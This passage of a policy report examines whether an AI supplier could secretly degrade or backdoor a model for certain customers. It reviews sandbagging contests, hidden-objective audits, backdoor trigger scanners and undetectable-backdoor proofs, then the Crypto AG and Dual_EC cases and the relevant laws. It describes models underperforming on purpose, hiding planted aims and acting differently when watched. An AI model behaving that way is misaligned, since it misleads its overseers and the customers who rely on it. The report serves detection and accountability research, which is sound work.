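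Further training was the most useful method, despite the poor score. The team trained a copy of a suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then tested the copy again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with the largest gains on the tests where it had been holding back most.

This method can go wrong, as it did with Oak. The team trained Oak on other subjects, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking example. After the contest, the researchers tried one, and Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. But giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13 points, so much of the larger gain was probably not deliberately hidden ability.

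Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and so did the trusted reference model on part of a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models became nearly perfect after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

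To use the method, an agency needs correct worked answers for the tasks on which it suspects the model. Resolved incidents could supply some, but open-ended work like a strategic assessment has no agreed right answer.

A helpful-only version may not be enough on its own to detect sandbagging. The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this didn't raise either sandbagger's scores. A supplier's helpful-only version could therefore underperform in the same way as the standard one, and comparing the two would not expose the problem.

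Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. They expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to detect sabotage relatively easily. That is probably true of a model that gets worse at everything, but Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team eventually cleared it.

The contest involved only two difficult sandbagging models, both built from the same base model. Because the researchers trained them directly to underperform, they are a better stand-in for a dishonest supplier's model than for one that underperforms without being deliberately trained to. A real supplier might be harder to catch, since the contest rules barred the first team from training its models to evade tools that read internal activity.

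### Later work on sandbagging

Research from 2026 broadly supports these findings. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) treats it as established that someone with the weights can bring out hidden ability by training the model on correct examples. But probes work differently from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

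*Propensities Please* (2026) points out a more basic problem. Sandbagging means doing worse than one could, and nobody may know how well the model could do. The paper therefore tests whether a model would be inclined to sandbag if it had a reason. In one scenario, the model learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that developers remove abilities from any model that gets more than ten right. If it then starts giving wrong answers, it has shown that it is willing to sandbag, though not that it has done so on any real test.

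Anthropic's published check on Mythos 5 in June 2026 relied on reading transcripts. The company sampled 2,440: 1,700 from a helpful-only version taking biology tests, 500 from Mythos 5's cyber tasks and 240 from AI research tasks. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored each transcript for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a low threshold.

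In six of the nine, the helpful-only version considered refusing and then did the task. In two, its reasoning showed that it didn't intend to try very hard to get past the screening of DNA orders, which was one part of the work. In the last, it decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its benchmark result. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5, and thought the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on the results.

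This is decent evidence that Mythos 5 wasn't openly reasoning about how to fail. It is much weaker evidence against trained underperformance like Cedar's, which leaves no such reasoning. The sample also had no cyber transcripts from the helpful-only version, so the check can't show whether Mythos 5 was holding back in hacking compared with that version.

Anthropic also used its access to the weights to study whether Mythos 5 behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 200 scenarios, the company suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with acting differently under observation. The model then less often mentioned being in a test and misbehaved somewhat more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Part of the increase could be a side effect of the suppression itself, because suppressing some unrelated patterns changed the misbehaviour scores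 by similar amounts.

### Searching for a planted aim

A model can also perform well while pursuing an aim its owner doesn't know about. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The aim involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 flaws in these programs, such as scoring a recipe higher if it contains chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong. They trained the model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this aim.

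| Team | Access | Total hours of work before it found the key documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but not the main tool for reading internal activity | 10 |
| 4 | Online access only | Never found them, in more than 70 hours |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A single researcher on the first team entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviour and looked at which features became active. One of these features led to the documents about reward models.

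The third team never used its access to the weights, so this is weaker evidence for their value than it looks. The team got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the training data for those terms, but a search for two invented names led to the planted documents slightly sooner. Those documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts the teams received, or one in 10,000. The training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the weights. People who download an open-weight model usually have the weights without the data, and many government customers probably do too, but no team was in that position.

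Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have been unrealistically easy, because the planted documents stated the key facts outright. A hostile actor might also need fewer documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Finding 250 documents in the full training collection of a commercial model would be much harder than finding 450 in this sample.

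All four teams investigated a model with a secret aim, so the experiment can't show how often they would have accused a normal one. The British contest included three normal models, and the team wrongly accused all three at first. Researchers can now practise on an open copy of Anthropic's test model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

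### Scanning for triggers

Scanners use the weights to look for triggers that testers may never have thought to try.

Microsoft released research on one such scanner in February 2026. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a hidden behaviour, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then tries each phrase in a prompt. A real trigger tends to capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the answer much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner can succeed without finding the exact phrase.

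*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. That case is closer to the suspicion about DeepSeek-R1, which concerns varied code rather than one fixed sentence.

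Triggers that depend on a topic are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a hidden behaviour triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether they would reveal the trigger. Only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the behaviour. These texts would have given Microsoft's scanner very little evidence of the trigger.

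Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known hidden behaviour and tried to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of test cases, with about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters that were built with planted triggers. It assumes that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Automated searches that adjusted a prompt step by step found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

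A much simpler method worked wherever the trigger reliably produced the unwanted behaviour. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments to about 150 prompts, then ranked the candidates by how often they produced that behaviour. This takes roughly 3.6 million answers, which an agency could generate on its own machines. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor could try every fragment in a model's vocabulary, but not every combination of fragments. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often work, which suggests that testing single fragments would still catch some longer trigger phrases.

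It may be possible to read a trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on two small models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but in neither of the 2 cases where the attacker had prepared for the test. Many scanners probably have the same weakness, because researchers usually try them on models whose makers weren't trying to defeat them.

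Probes might help after deployment if scanning fails. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which probes detected when a model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Such a probe wouldn't find the trigger in advance, but it could warn an agency when somebody used it. Researchers had also built these models for the experiments.

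### The proof that some flaws are undetectable

Better scanners won't find every flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can give some models flaws that no practical test will find.

Their proofs concern models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can get whatever decision they want by slightly altering any application, perhaps changing only the last digits of the amount. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can tell the bank's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

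Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two situations:

| | The tester sees only inputs and outputs | The tester also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points, or about patterns hidden in random data, are very hard to solve |

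Most cryptographers accept these assumptions, and much of modern encryption depends on the first.

In the first situation, the backdoor opens only for an input that contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A tester could try inputs for years without finding one that works. Reading the model's code wouldn't help the tester find one either, but it might reveal the mechanism that checks signatures, since the proof doesn't guarantee that this mechanism is hidden.

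In the second situation, even someone who reads every weight can't tell that there is a backdoor. One of the two kinds of network makes its decision like this:

decision = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

Here x is the input. Training sets the w values, while the g and b values are random numbers that stay fixed. A dishonest trainer can replace the g and b values with numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can alter x so that every cosine changes sign, which reverses the decision.

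The trainer in this proof uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So even proof that a supplier had run the agreed training program wouldn't rule out a backdoor, unless somebody also certified where the random numbers came from.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the second proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. It doesn't cover large language models, because training gives their weights no such simple distribution and a change in one layer affects the layers after it. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended the idea to language models, but with a cryptographic technique so inefficient that it remains far from practical.

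The proofs also depend on a trigger that nobody would type by accident. A model that writes worse code for hospitals in Taiwan has to react to requests that those hospitals would naturally send, and a tester can send the same requests. An attacker who wants the protection of a secret key has to get a specially prepared input to the model each time. This method is a danger to a security agency, whose analysts give the model files written by their adversaries, but it is much less useful for secretly giving a whole country a worse product.

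### How opaque is a model?

How far the US government's lawyers were right to call AI "opaque" depends on the flaw.

If a supplier secretly made its model worse at planning missions and the Department of War had access to the weights, the department could probably recover much of the lost skill by training a copy on its own solved cases. If an ordinary word or subject triggered the flaw, scanners and paired prompts would have some chance of finding it. That chance is hard to estimate for a model like Claude, because published tests have used models of up to 14 billion parameters for Microsoft's scanner and 70 billion in *ToxScreen*, and leading commercial models are probably much larger.

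If a capable supplier tied the flaw to a secret key, no known test would reliably find it, so the lawyers were right to that extent. But no other supplier, including those the department still trusts, can prove that its model is free of such a flaw either.

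## Could documents, auditors or insiders reveal a secret arrangement?

Tests can show that a model treats one customer worse than another, but they seldom show why. The reason is more likely to appear in a contract, a payment record, an email or a training instruction. An arrangement between a supplier and a state nearly always produces some of these, so exposing it depends heavily on who can read them.

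Most customers can't detect a secret arrangement themselves. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust its provider to give appropriate answers. Governments once had to trust the makers of encryption products in a similar way, and at least one state exploited that trust, probably more than once.

### Crypto AG

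Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is based on the two agencies' internal histories of the operation.

An encryption machine of this kind produces a stream of random-looking characters and combines it with the message. In the 1960s an NSA analyst realised that an electronic circuit could seem to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released a model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The rigging sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

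Some engineers at Crypto AG noticed weaknesses in its encryption machines. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed Syrian customers' machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Two other engineers found that they could break one device by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it wouldn't be able to read messages encrypted with it. Managers stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks.

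The agencies prepared for discovery. According to the BND's history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anybody found the flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". This worked on Argentina, which suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982. The company's scientific adviser, who was working for the agencies, told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken a different, outdated device, and they kept buying from the company.

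Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the rigging, but came home suspicious and went to the press. In 1994 he and Frutiger appeared on Swiss television, and Crypto's chief executive went on air to deny charges he knew were true. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on an employee's notes of a 1970s meeting with NSA officials. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

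The histories settled the matter in February 2020, 53 years after the first NSA-designed machine and 26 years after the television programme. The CIA had completed its 96-page account in 2004, and German officials had compiled theirs in 2008. Neither government disputed that the documents were genuine.

A Swiss parliamentary committee with access to secret files then investigated how the secret had lasted. According to the translated summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who owned the company since the autumn of 1993. Within the service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated Crypto in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it, while the intelligence service kept what it knew from the country's political leaders. Between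 2011 and 2014 the service's successor destroyed correspondence with foreign services that it should have kept, but other files survived in a former army bunker.

The committee also found that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and thought it important that Swiss officials could inspect the devices they bought and influence their design. Another Swiss company sold the government insecure equipment, and the defence department took measures once it found out. So a customer with a right to inspect may be able to protect itself without learning who was behind the flaw.

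### Dual_EC_DRBG

In the second case, outsiders found the flaw first. Encryption software needs random numbers for its secret keys, and usually generates them by stretching a small amount of real randomness into a long series. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for doing this. The US standards institute, NIST, adopted it in June 2006, after the international standards body ISO had done so.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator has a secret internal number, s, and calculates two things:

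output = first coordinate of (s × Q)

next secret number = first coordinate of (s × P)

Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d × Q, and kept d. That person sees one output, works out the point s × Q from it, and multiplies by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. The real generator trims each output slightly, so the person with d has to try tens of thousands of possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. To anyone without d, the outputs look close to random.

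Some of the people writing the standards had early suspicions. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email from October 2004 in which NIST's John Kelsey asked a colleague, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key", which meant that somebody could have the private key, d. He added that Q could be generated another way, but the NSA had rejected that method and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Kelsey wrote a decade later that he hadn't understood why this was significant.

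Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly demonstrated the problem in August 2007. That November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that it "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers, and it kept the method in its standard.

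NIST's answer was literally defensible, because the mathematics proved that a key could exist but not that anybody had kept it. But it was a poor reason to keep the method, which was slow and biased. NIST could have recommended a new Q generated in a way that anyone could check.

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a $10 million contract with the security company RSA, which made the method the default in its widely used BSAFE software. The report cited two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous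 year.

RSA denied ever entering a contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said it had chosen the method in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgement after 2007. Several current and former employees told Menn that the government had misled the company. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, thought RSA was probably telling the truth about what it knew when it signed. But it pointed out that RSA's statement explained only why the company had kept the method as an option after 2007, not why it had kept it as the default.

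In September 2013, NIST told people to stop using the method. It dropped the method from a draft of the standard in April 2014 (NIST, *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1*, 2014) and made the removal final the following year. The leaks came six years after the public demonstration and almost nine after Kelsey's question.

The evidence is strong but less complete than for Crypto AG, because nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds d. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, warns that with suspected back doors "you never really get absolute proof", because there is usually a possible innocent explanation.

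In both cases, specialists found technical grounds for suspicion years before documents showed who was responsible. Nobody can tell from these cases how often such arrangements happen, because the ones that stayed secret can't be counted. An AI company may find it harder to keep an arrangement secret, because it replaces its models every few months and would need people to train, test and install each secret version. Crypto could sell the same rigged design for years. However, Crypto's engineers could recognise a bad algorithm by studying it, and nobody can do that reliably with a model's weights.

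### Records the public can see today

System cards are the most detailed documents that developers routinely publish, and one revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But the developer decides what a system card includes, and the card for a public model needn't describe a separate version for an intelligence agency.

Usage policies are easier to monitor, because anyone can save a copy and compare it with the next one. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Use-Restriction Carve-Out* tracks the clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for governments. ConductAtlas stores a dated copy of the policy with a cryptographic fingerprint, so Anthropic could not rewrite the clause and claim that it had always read that way. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic alone judges whether its safeguards for a government customer are adequate.

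That record starts on 6 March 2026, after the break with the Department of War, so it doesn't show earlier wording. It also lists a change on 27 February, described as requiring defence contractors to find alternatives to Claude, but this seems to refer to the President's ban rather than the policy's text. A tracker like this is good evidence of what a company told the public, but not of what its contracts allow.

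Procurement records can reveal that a contract exists. They typically list the supplier, the price and a short description, which is rarely enough to show which guardrails a model has, and agencies can withhold classified contracts. Freedom of information requests sometimes reveal more. Bernstein and colleagues drew on NIST documents released through two such requests, one involving a member of Congress. But NIST is a civilian agency, and the NSA would probably have refused the same request on national security grounds.

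Court cases can bring out much more, because witnesses testify under oath and each side has a reason to expose the other. The public learned from sworn statements in the Pentagon case that Anthropic can't change a model after delivery. But that evidence came out because the supplier and the customer were in a dispute, and neither will sue if both are happy with a secret arrangement.

### What the new laws require

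Several recent laws oblige large developers to publish safety information, and some of them let outsiders check it. They differ in how far they reach into government work:

| Measure | When it applies | Main requirements | Versions built for defence or intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some staff | Partly covered, but risks from lawful federal activity don't count and a conflicting federal contract wins |
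| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours | Partly covered, with the same exclusion for lawful federal activity |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar documents, plus a yearly independent audit | Partly covered, with the same exclusion |
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Technical documentation; testing and incident reports for the most capable models | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
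| White House commitments | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Unsettled |

The three state laws share a key definition, that of "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Californian law, defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

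Most of what a state might secretly want from a developer falls outside that definition. The definition doesn't include mass surveillance or writing insecure code for foreign customers. It probably doesn't cover a hacking operation directed by an NSA officer either, because the operation has human oversight.

The definition then excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois copied them. The exclusion covers a kind of risk, not every model an agency uses. If criminals stole a permissive version from an agency, the exclusion would not apply, because the danger would not come from lawful federal activity. It also does not cover risks from a version loosened for a foreign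 government or an American state's police.

California's law might force a developer to disclose that a government version exists. It requires a public report whenever a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, and an intelligence agency would seem to be a third party. However, developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The report must give the model's intended uses, but the only restrictions it must list are "generally applicable" ones, so it could leave out an exception written for one agency. Versions supplied mainly for evaluation don't count as deployed.

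Developers in California and New York may also redact their reports to protect national security or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could ask for the full text during that time, but Crypto AG's secret lasted about 50 years.

California's law also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Read literally, this exception would let an agency override a disclosure duty by writing secrecy into the contract. The clause mentions only contracts with the developer, so it might not cover a model the agency gets through another company.

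The most useful provision against secretly weakening guardrails may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it. A company that tells the public its biological safeguards apply to every customer, then removes them for a foreign ministry, could be breaking this rule in California and New York. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

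New York's penalties are slightly higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature cut them from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Illinois went further than the other states by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with its AI safety act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This will be the first time an American state requires an outsider to look beyond a developer's published account. But if a secret version of a model creates only the kind of risk the act doesn't cover, an auditor could truthfully certify that the developer complies.

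### Europe and the White House

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A product like Claude Gov fits that description, and its American customers are outside the EU anyway. If a company also sells the system for civilian work, the Act covers the civilian use.

The act could therefore do more about a hidden flaw in an ordinary product than about loose guardrails in a secret one. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through the developer's service or other technical means, including source code. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale, and that fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.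 If European customers were getting deliberately worse code, the Commission would have the power and the motive to investigate.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary. Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

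Those standards may determine whether the auditors see models built for defence. The White House is well placed to arrange this access, since it can grant security clearances and order agencies to cooperate. But it also has a conflict of interest, because the suspected arrangement would be between a supplier and the same government that organised the audit.

### When the evidence stays secret

Outside evaluators already work under restrictions like the ones a national-security auditor would face. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR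 had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

That concern is reasonable, but the assessment was still useful. METR told readers about the redactions and said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator can evidently contradict a company in public without publishing all its evidence. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against the redacted material, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to see that material.

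Classification is a bigger obstacle than commercial redaction. A company can decide to release its own trade secrets, but it can't release a government's classified information. It may not even be able to show a classified contract to its own safety team if they lack clearances. Employees could then honestly tell the public that they know of no special arrangement, as most of Crypto's staff could have.

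### Staff who speak

Insiders are often the first to suspect something, and they take most of the risk. When Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger, the CIA was furious only because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge such cases from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

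The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about what its staff may tell even a trusted evaluator, and it can enforce them more readily against people whose message it dislikes. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts, and nothing in it suggests a secret deal with a government. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an outside evaluator.

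California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's transparency rules to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

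SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who retrains a model for an intelligence agency might not count as a covered employee, and loosening the model's guardrails might not count as a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, and SB 53 leaves it in place. Cooley reports that New York's original RAISE Act had a section protecting employees and contractors, which the amended version dropped.

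State laws also can't authorise anyone to reveal classified information, but there are federal channels for reporting concerns that involve it. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees of an intelligence contractor can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. Such a report might stop an unlawful arrangement, but the public might never hear about it.

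### What a cleared auditor could certify

An auditor with a security clearance could read the contracts, inspect the models and publish a short statement that gives away very little. For example:

| What the auditor could publish | What it would help to rule out | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprints of every model version, filter and system prompt supplied to government customers | Swapping or altering one of them after the audit | Which agency has which version, and what it does |
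| Whether every loosened guardrail falls into a category that the developer has announced | Covert loosening | The contract, the agency and its uses |
| Whether any training instruction, filter or account setting makes answers worse without telling the user | Strategic degradation that somebody wrote down | The instructions and settings |
| Whether an inspector general or a legislative committee has seen the full agreement | A deal known only to the supplier and the agency | The agreement |
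| Whether anyone refused the auditor a record or an interview | A clean result based on selected papers | The record |

The second item works only if the developer has announced something specific. An auditor could have checked whether a contract complied with Anthropic's older list of prohibitions, but the company's current policy is too vague for a yes-or-no answer.

The auditor could also use fingerprints for paperwork, by adding a long random code to a signed contract, calculating the fingerprint of the whole file and publishing only that fingerprint. The random code would stop outsiders from guessing the contract's wording and testing their guesses against the fingerprint. If the government declassified the contract 20 years later, anyone could check that it was the document the auditor had seen. If the file were destroyed, the fingerprint would still prove that it had existed.

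No auditor could guarantee that a model has no backdoor tied to a secret key, or find an agreement that nobody wrote down. Crypto's first deal with American intelligence was a handshake over dinner at a Washington club in 1951. When the company's founder fell ill three decades later, a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days going through his office files and removed the incriminating ones.

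A clearance also doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell the auditor the truth. The Swiss parliamentary committee had the right to know its country's secrets, and in 2007 officials briefed it on how the intelligence service decrypted foreign messages. They gave it a fact sheet explaining that many manufacturers built weaknesses into their devices for some customers, but they never mentioned Crypto AG. The committee learned the truth only when it demanded the files itself, after the press had obtained the CIA's history. An auditor of AI models would need the same power to choose which records to open and which staff to question, and shouldn't depend on either the supplier or the agency for the job.
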